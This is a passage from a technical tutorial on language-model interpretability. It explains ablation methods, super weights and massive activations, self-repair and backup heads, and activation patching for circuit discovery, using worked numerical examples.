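They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce the natural sequence of outputs without using the first curve. For weekdays, the curve matched the resulting path much better than a straight line did (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). The match was weaker for ages (0.47 against 0.24). This is good evidence that the curved arrangement matters for these answers. The method is less useful for a concept such as sentiment in free text, because nobody has a list of intermediate values to draw the curve through. It also replaces the whole activation at that layer, so it doesn't isolate one property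 from the other information about the text.

### Differences between individual prompts

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that concepts are directions but drops the one that independent concepts are perpendicular. When directions overlap, as in superposition, pushing along one also affects the others.

For each prompt, the axis of the cylinder is the difference between the model's activation on that prompt and its activation when the prompt also asks for the concept. An ordinary steering vector, averaged over many texts, has one part along this axis and another perpendicular to it. According to the hypothesis, the perpendicular part helps bring out the concept if it points into some sectors around the axis, and hinders this if it points into others.

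One experiment tested the role of the perpendicular part by shrinking it in 25 steps and trying 25 steering strengths at each step, using concepts from *AxBench*. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a larger perpendicular part made the concept appear at lower strengths but also made the text break down sooner. Some of this may be due to length alone, since shrinking one part of a vector shortens the whole vector.

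They also argue that one can't predict the helpful sectors from the axis and the steering vector, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. Consistent with this, prompts with similar axes did not need similar strengths (the correlation was −0.034). But the log-odds account could also explain this result, because two prompts with the same axis can start from different odds and therefore need different strengths, even if the vector affects both in the same way. The proof also covers only predictions from those two vectors, so examining what later layers read might still allow better predictions.

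### When a readable property gives no control

Sometimes a direction predicts an outcome well but isn't useful for steering at any strength or position. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that represents whether a model's reasoning is on the right track. They trained a 3-million-parameter transformer on an arithmetic game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back after a wrong step. For example, it can reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75.

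Probes predicted from the model's activations whether its final answer would be right, with an AUC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution. The researchers then steered the model with probe directions, differences of means, and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. They compared its answers to 256 held-out problems with and without steering. In the main tests on attention heads, no setting corrected more than five wrong answers. One setting that used differences of means corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones, one that used optimised vectors corrected five and spoiled three, and adding probe directions at all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Choosing heads by how well they separated right from wrong answers was not consistently better than choosing them at random.

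The vectors did change the length of the solutions and how often the model backtracked. The test used only 256 problems, so it could have missed a gain of one or two percentage points, and a model this small may not resemble a large one. The result is still plausible, because a signal that the current path can reach 425 doesn't contain the next step, so strengthening it wouldn't necessarily help the model find that step.

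## Ablating a component and choosing what replaces it

Projecting out a direction removes one coordinate of an activation. To find out what a whole head or MLP layer contributes, researchers ablate it by replacing its output with something else. Even deleting a component is equivalent to replacing its output with zeros. The measured effect of an ablation therefore always depends on both the component's actual output and the replacement.

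### Five replacements

Let A(x) be the component's output on the prompt x. Researchers mainly use five replacements:

| Ablation | Replacement for A(x) | What the effect measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The whole output, including any part that is the same on every prompt |
| Mean | The average of A(x′) over a reference set of prompts | How this prompt differs from the average |
| Resample | A(x′) for a prompt x′ drawn at random from that set | How this prompt differs from another one |
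| Counterfactual | A(x*), where x* is the counterfactual prompt for x | The fact that differs between x and x* |
| Optimal | The constant a* that does the least damage | The damage that no constant can avoid |

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) point out in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that zero ablation is equivalent to deleting the component, and mean ablation is equivalent to replacing it with a fixed vector that the model adds on every input.

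Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. If M(x) is the model's normal prediction and M(x, a) its prediction with the component's output set to a, then

a* = the a that minimises the average over x of L( M(x, a), M(x) )

where L measures how far apart two predictions are, for example by KL divergence. Gradient descent finds a*, usually starting from the mean.

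Counterfactual ablation is the same operation as patching an activation from the corrupted run into the clean one. Li and Janson call it a partial ablation because x* shares most of its words with x, so the replacement still carries information about x. They call the other four types total ablations.

### One head, three results

In the toy example about Mr Dursley, head A adds 3 to the logit of "urs" minus the logit of "avis". Suppose that on the counterfactual prompt, "Mr Davis was thin and bold. Mr D", it copies "avis" instead and contributes −3. Suppose also that five in six prompts in the reference set are about Mr Dursley and the rest about Mr Davis. The average contribution is then (5 · 3 − 3) / 6 = 2. If we consider only what the head adds to the output directly, its importance on the Dursley prompt is

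- 3 − 0 = 3 with zero ablation,
- 3 − 2 = 1 with mean ablation,
- 3 − (−3) = 6 with counterfactual ablation.

The head copies the name on every prompt, but mean ablation makes it look unimportant because most of the reference prompts have the same answer. If the reference set had equal numbers of Dursley and Davis prompts, the average would be 0 and mean ablation would also give 3. The result of a mean ablation is hard to interpret unless the researchers say which prompts they averaged over.

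Resampling from the original set changes nothing five times in six and lowers the logit difference by 6 once in six, so the average drop is 1, the same as with mean ablation. The two agree here because the direct contribution is a simple sum. They can differ when later layers respond to the change, or when we measure the effect with KL divergence.

### Direct and total effect

The direct effect is the change in the output if every other component keeps writing what it wrote before. One can compute it from a single run on the prompt:

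1. Store what each component writes at the last position, and the scale of the final normalisation.
2. Exchange the head's write for its replacement, a, and leave the other writes unchanged.
3. Apply the stored scale and the unembedding, and record how far the logit difference falls.

With the scale included in *u*, as before, this comes to u · (A(x) − a).

The total effect includes the response of later layers, so it requires a second run:

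1. Run the model normally and record the logit difference.
2. Run it again with the head's output replaced by a, and let all later layers recompute.
3. Subtract the new logit difference from the old one.

In the toy example, head A contributed 3, head B 1 and the MLP layer −0.5, for a total logit difference of 3.5. Suppose the MLP layer comes after head A and contributes 1 instead of −0.5 when head A's output is set to zero. With the scale held fixed, the logit difference falls to 2. The direct effect of zero ablation is 3, but the total effect is only 1.5, because the change in the MLP layer's output offsets half of the direct effect. This is called self-repair, and it is common enough to need separate treatment.

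The total effect can also be larger than the direct effect. For example, the previous-token head that feeds head A has no direct effect on the final prediction, so a list of components ranked by direct effect would leave it out.

One can also ablate a single connection. Li and Janson describe the model as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to another, and they ablate an edge by replacing that output only for the receiving component. Ablating the edge from a head to the final output measures the head's direct effect.

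### How far the replacements disagree

Li and Janson compared the replacements on every attention head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task. To make the counterfactual prompts, they swapped the names for random ones that did not repeat. They measured the total effect as the change in the model's predictions.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Effect of optimal ablation as a share of this one (median component) |
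|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation had nine times the effect of optimal ablation. The ranking of the components also changed, so researchers who ablate with zeros may pick out different heads than researchers who use counterfactual prompts.

Li and Janson explain the gap by distinguishing two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information about the prompt, while spoofing inserts information that is false or conflicts with the rest of the activations. If we resample head A's output from a Davis prompt, the model loses the evidence for "urs" (deletion) and also receives evidence for "avis" (spoofing).

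Li and Janson prove that optimal ablation does the least damage of any total ablation. A replacement that is independent of the prompt is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and the average damage over those constants can't be lower than the damage done by the best one. Since the best constant contains no information about the prompt, they attribute any extra damage from another total ablation to spoofing.

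The proof is sound, but the least possible damage is only one reasonable definition of importance. Gradient descent chooses a* for the task, so the constant may help the remaining components compensate for the ablation. If a component only supplies a constant, optimal ablation can supply the same one, and the component will seem unimportant. It is therefore safest to treat the measured importance as a lower bound. The high correlation with counterfactual ablation is also limited support, since Li and Janson themselves consider counterfactual ablation imperfect.

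Optimal ablation gave a sharper result than noise in tracing factual recall in GPT-2 XL. It replaced the embeddings of each sentence's subject with a trained constant instead of adding noise to them. When five neighbouring attention layers at a time were then restored at the last token, the largest recovery was 42.6% with the constant and 20.2% with noise, while the average recovery around layers 15 to 23 was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. This adds to the evidence that noise blurs such results.

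### Which unit, and at which position

Researchers can ablate a layer, a head, a neuron or a single weight. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can also ablate an expert, which is one of several alternative MLPs in a layer. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal. A large unit may contain parts whose effects cancel out. If the unit is small, another part of the model is more likely to do the same job and hide the effect of ablating it.

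Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, ran into the second problem. They set heads to zero in an English-to-French translation model and in BERT, a language model, both old and small by current standards. The part of the translation model that processes the English text has 96 self-attention heads. Only eight of them significantly changed translation quality when ablated alone, and removing four of those eight improved it. At the significance level they used, about one head in 96 would appear significant by chance.

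The other 88 heads could not all be removed at once. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's without a noticeable loss. Performance dropped sharply after that. Most layers still worked with a single head, but in one layer that connects the French output to the English input, keeping only the best head lowered the translation score from 36 to about 22.

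*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of head ablation, explains that if two heads do the same thing, removing either has little effect, while removing both has a large one. A head's importance therefore depends on what else is in the model, and single ablations can't measure it. How much of a model can be removed also depends on how much it still has to do. García-Carrasco and colleagues removed up to 83% of a model's parameters while keeping its ability to perform one narrow task.

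For neurons, the usual reference is Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They studied image classifiers and asked whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. Their selectivity index compares a unit's average activity on its favourite class, μ_max, with its average activity on the rest, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

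A unit with an average activity of 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Ablating more selective units did not consistently do more damage, as it should if such a unit were the network's cat detector. The rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was only 0.095 in a network that classifies handwritten digits. It was −0.428 in one that classifies small photographs, mostly because of that network's early layers.

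Later work complicates this result, which also predates modern language models. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), one follow-up confirmed it for single units but found signs that selectivity is mildly beneficial when many units are ablated together. Other researchers found that ablating units selective for linguistic features did more harm than ablating less selective ones. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on single-unit ablation may explain the conflict. The evidence still supports a narrower conclusion, that a neuron's clear response to one thing doesn't show that the network depends on it.

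Morcos and colleagues found that mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation in their photograph classifiers, the opposite of what people usually expect in language models. This is likely because the units in these classifiers output zero whenever their input is negative, so later layers often receive a zero from them and may seldom receive the mean.

The result also depends on which token positions are ablated. Ablating the previous-token head only at the end of the Dursley text would miss its role in feeding head A, while ablating it at every position could also disrupt other uses of the head. Researchers can compare the two ablations, as they can with patching.

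For mean ablation, researchers also have to decide whether to average over positions. In Meta's LLaMA-2 13B, one entry of the residual stream is around −1,280 at the first token and tiny by comparison at other positions. Its average over a 100-token text would be roughly −13, which is wrong at every position. If the prompts share a template, averaging across prompts separately at each position is better.

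### One weight that breaks a model

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the ablated model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Removing 7,000 other very large weights instead, some larger than this one, barely lowered accuracy.

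This weight connects one neuron in the third MLP layer to one entry of the residual stream. At a particular token, that neuron is unusually active, and the weight turns its activity into an enormous value that stays in the stream through the later layers. By the usual logic of ablation, the weight is the most important part of the model, but it would be a mistake to conclude that it stores what the model knows about winter or language.

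Sun, Chen and colleagues had already studied such values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). In LLaMA-2 7B, they occur in entries 1415 and 2533 of the residual stream, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The super weight that Yu and colleagues found in that model writes to entry 2533. The largest massive activation averages about 2,557 and varies little between texts (a standard deviation of 141), so it can carry little information about any particular text.

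When Sun and colleagues zeroed up to four of these values in LLaMA-2 7B, at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became too high to compute and average accuracy fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did not reduce performance. Setting the original values to their means instead left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%, so the model depends on them, but as constants.

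Normalisation helps explain why removing the constant does so much damage. Each layer first divides the stream by its overall size. With two massive entries of about 2,557 and −1,507 among 4,096, the divisor is about 46, and an ordinary entry of 0.2 shrinks to 0.004. Zeroing the massive entries makes the divisor far smaller, so the other entries at that token reach the next layer many times larger than usual. Sun and colleagues also found that attention heads in later layers put most of their attention on the tokens with massive activations, and that these tokens add nearly the same vector everywhere. Removing the massive values disturbs this pattern on every input.

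The super weight's effect comes only partly from the massive activation it normally creates. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored that activation, the model recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text was still 721.

### Telling breakage from loss of function

Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation is a useful check on any large ablation effect. If setting a component's output to zero ruins the model's performance but setting it to its mean does not, either the model depended on a constant from that component or zero was outside the range that later layers can handle. Either way, the damage from zero ablation isn't evidence that the component processes anything specific to the prompt.

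Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, ran this check on a wider range of models. They computed separate means for the first token and for later ones. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of the models:

| Model | Original | Massive values set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
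| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26,200,000 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Mean ablation was harmless in all of these models, while the effect of zero ablation ranged from negligible to catastrophic, even between two sizes of Gemma 2. Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models zero ablation would break, so it may be unsafe in a new model even if it was safe in a similar one.

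The super weight finding has replicated where researchers tested the published locations. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the weights at those locations in five models, and perplexity rose by a factor of several hundred or more in each. Zeroing the two largest weights they could find in five other models had practically no effect, so they concluded that the phenomenon is not universal.

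That conclusion is stronger than the test supports. Yu and colleagues located super weights by looking for spikes in activations, and had already shown that the largest weights are often unimportant. Two of the five unaffected models were Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, which Owen and colleagues had broken by zeroing massive activations. These models therefore depend on a few extreme values, whether or not a single weight produces them.

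How bad the damage looked also depended on the measure. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73% to 61%. Someone who checked only the multiple-choice score might have missed that the model could no longer predict ordinary text. Measuring perplexity on unrelated text is therefore a second way to check whether an ablation has broken the model, in addition to using the mean instead of zero as the replacement.

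A large ablation effect also doesn't identify a good place to modify a model. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 4,096 super-weight positions in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61% to 26%, close to chance. Training the same number of random positions in the same layers raised it to 64%, though they ran this comparison only once.

Mean ablation can break a model by introducing an activation that never normally occurs. For example, if a head represents the day of the week as a point on a circle, the mean lies at the centre, which doesn't correspond to any day. One can test for this problem by resampling the head's output from other prompts that call for the same day. If the model answers correctly with the resampled output but fails with the mean, the failure could come from losing the day or from the abnormal activation, so it doesn't show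 which information the model needs from the head. Resampling from prompts about a different day avoids the abnormal activation, and if the head supplies the day, the answer should change to match.

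## When the rest of the model compensates for an ablation

An ablation that barely changes the output doesn't prove that the component was unimportant, because later components can make up for the loss, as the MLP layer did in the toy ledger for "Mr Dursley". Suppose now that head B comes after head A and responds instead of the MLP layer:

| Part | Intact model | After ablating head A |
|---|---|---|
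| Head A | 3 | 0 |
| Head B | 1 | 2.5 |
| MLP layer | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Ablating head A removes its direct contribution of 3, but the logit difference falls by only 1.5 because self-repair makes up the rest. If head B's contribution had risen to 4, the ablation would not have changed the logit difference, even though head A supplies most of it in the intact model.

### Measuring self-repair

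Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define it as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. Using the logit difference instead, the ledger gives −1.5 − (−3) = 1.5. They measured both changes by resample ablation, replacing the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. They let all later parts recompute, and kept the original normalisation scale for the direct effects.

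An output from an unrelated text usually has a direct effect near zero, so ΔDE is roughly minus the original direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about 0.3. Self-repair is negative if later components add less to the logit without the head, and Rushing and Nanda regard this as breakage.

They measured this for individual heads in several families of models on ordinary text. Most heads matter on only a few tokens, so for each head they averaged over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The rest of the model partly compensated for ablating many of the heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the original effect, so the ablation raised the correct token's logit. Multiplying an ablation result by a fixed factor therefore can't correct for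 self-repair.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues came across compensation while studying the indirect-object task. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 copy "Mary" to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. When they ablated these heads, other heads copied the name instead. They called these other heads backup name movers and described them as copying the name only when the regular name movers are missing.

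In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured how well the backups compensate. Ablating all three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and found that the rest of the model compensated. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical serpent that grows new heads. They also found that late MLP layers partly cancel what earlier layers write, and they called this erasure.

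Self-repair can occur without backup components when a later component normally erases part of an earlier one's output. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Attention heads can also do this. Callum McDougall and colleagues showed that head 10.7, one of the heads that hurt performance on the indirect-object task, suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. When the name movers are ablated, head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it subtracts less from the logit.

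### Normalisation and single neurons

Rushing and Nanda expected later heads and MLP layers to explain nearly all self-repair, but part of it came from the final normalisation. Consider a head with nothing after it except the normalisation and the unembedding. If S is the normalisation's divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor afterwards,

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

As in the first toy ledger, ablation usually shortens the residual stream, so S/S′ is above 1 and normalisation scales up what remains. With a ratio of 1.02, a logit of 12 and a direct effect of 0.5, the logit changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so normalisation alone offsets nearly half of the loss.

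For one last-layer head in Pythia 160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been contributing to it.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. Their introduction describes the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the ledger, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.9, or 60% of the self-repair. They also capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100, so an average of 30% could mean that normalisation made up for the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

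A few neurons in the last MLP layer also compensated strongly. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most on each token made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect on over 40% of the selected tokens. But choosing the largest of the layer's 11,008 changes on each token will tend to turn up a large one, and many other neurons changed slightly in ways that cancelled out. In most of the models examined, the strongest neurons typically lowered the right token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation, which is erasure by single neurons. The strongest neurons also differed between texts. For one head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

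It is also unclear why models compensate at all, since ordinary training doesn't involve ablating heads. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can do the same task, and that the first to do it also writes a signal that the task is complete. In support, they found that the backup heads copied names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, the model did not seem to compensate for ablating previous-token and induction heads, so the idea probably doesn't apply to every head.

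### Ranking components by how much their effect grows

Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of components already known to matter. They call the method conditional co-ablation:

1. Ablate each candidate alone and measure how much the output changes.
2. Remove the known set and record the new output.
3. With the set still removed, ablate each candidate again and measure the further change.
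4. Subtract the first change from the second, and rank the candidates by the result.

In the ledger, ablating head B costs 1 while head A is present and 2.5 after we remove head A, so its effect grows by 1.5. (This assumes that nothing after head B responds.) Gong and colleagues measure the change over the whole vocabulary instead of one logit difference. If v_i is the change in token i's logit and p_i its probability in the intact model, the size of the change is

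Σ p_i · (v_i − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ p_i · v_i

averaged over prompts. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that all logits share.

Measurements on the intact model may not be enough to identify a backup. Suppose the output is q + (1 − q) · b, where b is the backup's activation and q is 1 while the known set is present and 0 after its removal. The output equals b once the known set is removed, but changing b in the intact model does nothing, so the backup looks exactly like an irrelevant component there.

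In GPT-2 small, they removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads. The table shows how well different rankings picked out the documented backups:

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Best attribution method using the intact model only | 0.665 |
| Effect after the removal only | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect, with normalisation frozen | 0.983 |
| Growth after removing other sets of three heads | 0.40 |

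The other sets matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output, so the method doesn't just pick out heads that respond to any disturbance. Because only eight of the 141 heads are documented backups, a high AUC can still leave several false positives near the top. Average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was 0.557, though the best intact-model method scored only 0.098. Ranking heads by how much their direct contribution to the right name changed gave a higher AUC of 0.971. But Wang and colleagues identified the backups in a similar way, and this ranking requires knowing which output to look for.

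Gong and colleagues also tested whether the selected heads produce the repair. They removed the name movers while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their intact outputs, so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads, though the random result varied widely. They also compared how the full model and a circuit without backups respond to losing the name movers. Adding the eight heads to the circuit cut the mismatch from 0.47 to 0.24. Heads chosen only by their effect after the removal cut it further, to 0.18, but matched the documented backups less well when ablated.

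The evidence beyond this example is weaker. The ranking agreed with the freezing measure in 11 of 12 tests covering four groups of heads, but the mean rank correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the top-ranked heads completed a circuit better than random heads, but they beat the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that self-repair has a single explanation. In their account, components that appear to compensate were already opposing the ablated component in the intact model, in proportion to its signal. The ablation only removes this opposition along with the signal.

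To test this, they change the signal by degrees. They take two prompts with opposite answers and call a component's activation a on the prompt at hand and a′ on its partner. With m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a, replacing the activation with v is a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two prompts' activations, so it no longer distinguishes the prompts. A dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation.

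Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner. Then m = 2 and Δ = −4, so zero ablation on the true statement is a dose of 2 · 2 / (−4) = −1. If another pair has activations of 4 and 3, then m = 3.5 and Δ = −1, and zero ablation is a dose of −7. If these two pairs are the whole reference set, the mean activation is 2.75, and the doses on the true statements are:

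| Replacement | Pair with 4 and 0 | Pair with 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| The pair's midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| Mean of all four activations | 0.375 | −1.5 |
| The partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| Zero | −1 | −7 |

On the false statement of the second pair, zero ablation is a dose of +7, which exaggerates the signal instead of removing it. The same ablation can therefore affect different prompts very differently. For name mover 9.6, the dose from mean ablation was near 0 on average, but it fell outside the range from −1 to 1 for 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for 9.9.

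In the main experiment, four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether statements were true or false. One or two neurons in each model, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They set the core to various doses and measured how much a later direction r, such as the one a single neuron writes, contributed to the right verdict. To do this, they replaced r's activation with its value on the partner prompt, where they had given the core the same dose, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. Between doses of −1 and 1, the contribution approximately followed what they call an affine law, a straight line that need not pass through zero:

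E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here own_r is the contribution of r at the midpoint, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to the core's signal. They call r a counterweight if γ_r is negative and a relay if it is positive. For one neuron in Qwen2.5 7B, the line is about −1.79 − 1.16λ. The neuron contributes −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 after a full swap. Someone who compared only the intact model with the midpoint would see the contribution rise by 1.16 and might call the neuron a backup, though it opposes the right verdict in all three cases.

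Ahmad and colleagues used the weights alone to select directions that raise or lower the scores of words about truth and falsity. Of the 81 directions that the core can affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Slopes tended to be larger for directions whose input weights align more closely with what the core writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but this alignment did not predict the slopes' signs or exact sizes.

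They repeated the test on the indirect-object task, varying the dose to heads 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers followed the law, all as counterweights. Five of these were backups, and the other two were name mover 10.0 and head 10.7. Head 10.7 had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest. Of the remaining three heads, two were backups that showed no measurable response. The third, head 11.10, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7, through which it receives much of the signal.

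The count of 68 comes from a test of whether each slope differs from zero, not whether the response is straight. To test that, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicted the results at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but a parabola predicted these results better, as did joining the neighbouring measurements. The response is therefore smooth and close to linear, but these results don't show that it is exactly straight. Beyond a dose of −1, it levels off.

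They also state that the main evidence comes from one task, with the answer read at one token. The GPT-2 test is small and depends partly on the measurements at a dose of 1. Without those measurements, one head that the intervention can't reach appears to respond, and two heads that it can reach no longer pass.

### Switches or standing opposition

In the previous section's example, head A contributes 3 on the Dursley prompt and −3 on the Davis prompt, so setting it to zero is a dose of 0. Head B contributes 1 at a dose of 1 and 2.5 at a dose of 0. If the opposition is standing, head B contributes 2.5 − 1.5λ at a dose of λ, or 1.75 at a dose of ½. If head B is a switch, its contribution might stay at 1 until head A's signal falls below some threshold, then jump to 2.5. An ordinary ablation tests only one dose, so it can't distinguish the two possibilities.

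The results at intermediate doses support standing opposition for most of the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested. Other results also fit it. Rushing and Nanda's erasure neurons already had negative effects before the ablation, and the backup heads' response in GPT-2 small grew as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. As a group, the backups were also already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57.

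Even if a component contributed nothing in the intact model, that wouldn't settle the matter, because it could still respond in proportion to what is missing. In Gong and colleagues' example, the backup contributes (1 − q) · b, which is zero in the intact model and rises steadily as q falls.

Head B's average response over many prompts can look gradual even if the head switches abruptly on each one, for example at a dose of 0.8 on some prompts and 0.2 on others. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of pairs, so plots for individual prompts would be stronger evidence. They accept that a component that barely responds to the core in the intact model might activate only under ablation, and say that finding one would refute their account in that setting.

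These results don't show that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, but they swapped activations, which need not reduce the norm of the residual stream as deletion does. They acknowledge that normalisation can contribute to self-repair after a deletion. Standing opposition probably explains much of what looks like backup behaviour, but not all self-repair.

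### Checking an ablation for compensation

1. Compute the direct and total effects on each prompt. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. Report the difference in logits, because percentages become extreme when the direct effect is small.
2. Repeat the ablation with the normalisation scales frozen at their intact values. Any repair that disappears came from normalisation. Use mean or resample ablation where possible, since zero ablation tends to change the length of the residual stream most.
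3. Ablate the component while holding later components at their intact outputs. If performance falls further, those components were compensating. Include components that oppose the right answer. Conditional co-ablation can miss these, because their own effect may shrink after the removal.
4. Use conditional co-ablation to find possible backups, then ablate the top candidates together with the original component on new prompts. As a control, remove other sets of components that have a similar depth and do similar damage.
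5. If the prompts come in pairs, calculate the dose on each one and report those outside the range from −1 to 1 separately. Test intermediate doses, and plot individual prompts as well as the average.
6. Conclude that the component is unimportant for the task only if its effect stays small in all these tests. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial self-repair seldom hides them from a circuit search. Borderline components are more likely to be wrongly included or left out.

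## Finding a circuit among attention heads and MLP layers

Ablating a component doesn't show which other components supply its input or use its output, so researchers also have to trace these connections to find a circuit. Most of their methods are forms of activation patching, and the direction of the patch affects which components they find.

### Restoring and corrupting an activation

Researchers can restore a clean activation in the corrupted run and check whether the right answer returns, or put a corrupted activation into the clean run and check whether the right answer disappears. They call these methods denoising and noising, respectively, although neither requires random noise.

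Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to explain why the results differ. Suppose components A and B both output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and component C combines their outputs. C is an AND gate if it outputs 1 only when both A and B do, and an OR gate if it outputs 1 when at least one of them does. Either way, C outputs 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

| Patch | Output of the AND gate | Output of the OR gate |
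|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | 0 (no effect) | 1 (restored) |
| Restore C in the corrupted run | 1 (restored) | 1 (restored) |
| Corrupt A in the clean run | 0 (broken) | 1 (no effect) |
| Corrupt C in the clean run | 0 (broken) | 0 (broken) |

Patching B gives the same results as patching A, so restoring one activation at a time finds both A and B in the OR gate but misses them in the AND gate. Corrupting one at a time does the opposite. If restoring an activation brings the behaviour back, that activation is sufficient for it. If corrupting an activation breaks the behaviour, that activation is necessary as long as everything else stays intact.

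Both gates resemble structures in real models. A head and its backup behave like an OR gate, so ablation alone makes the main head look less important than it is. An AND gate arises when a component needs two inputs at once. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, corrupting activations identifies the embeddings of both words, the head, and the neuron. Restoring them one at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head still leaves "Peace" missing.

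Restoring the neuron alone is enough because its clean activation already reflects both words. A set of activations that restores the behaviour may therefore leave out every part of the circuit that comes before it.

### Patching a single connection

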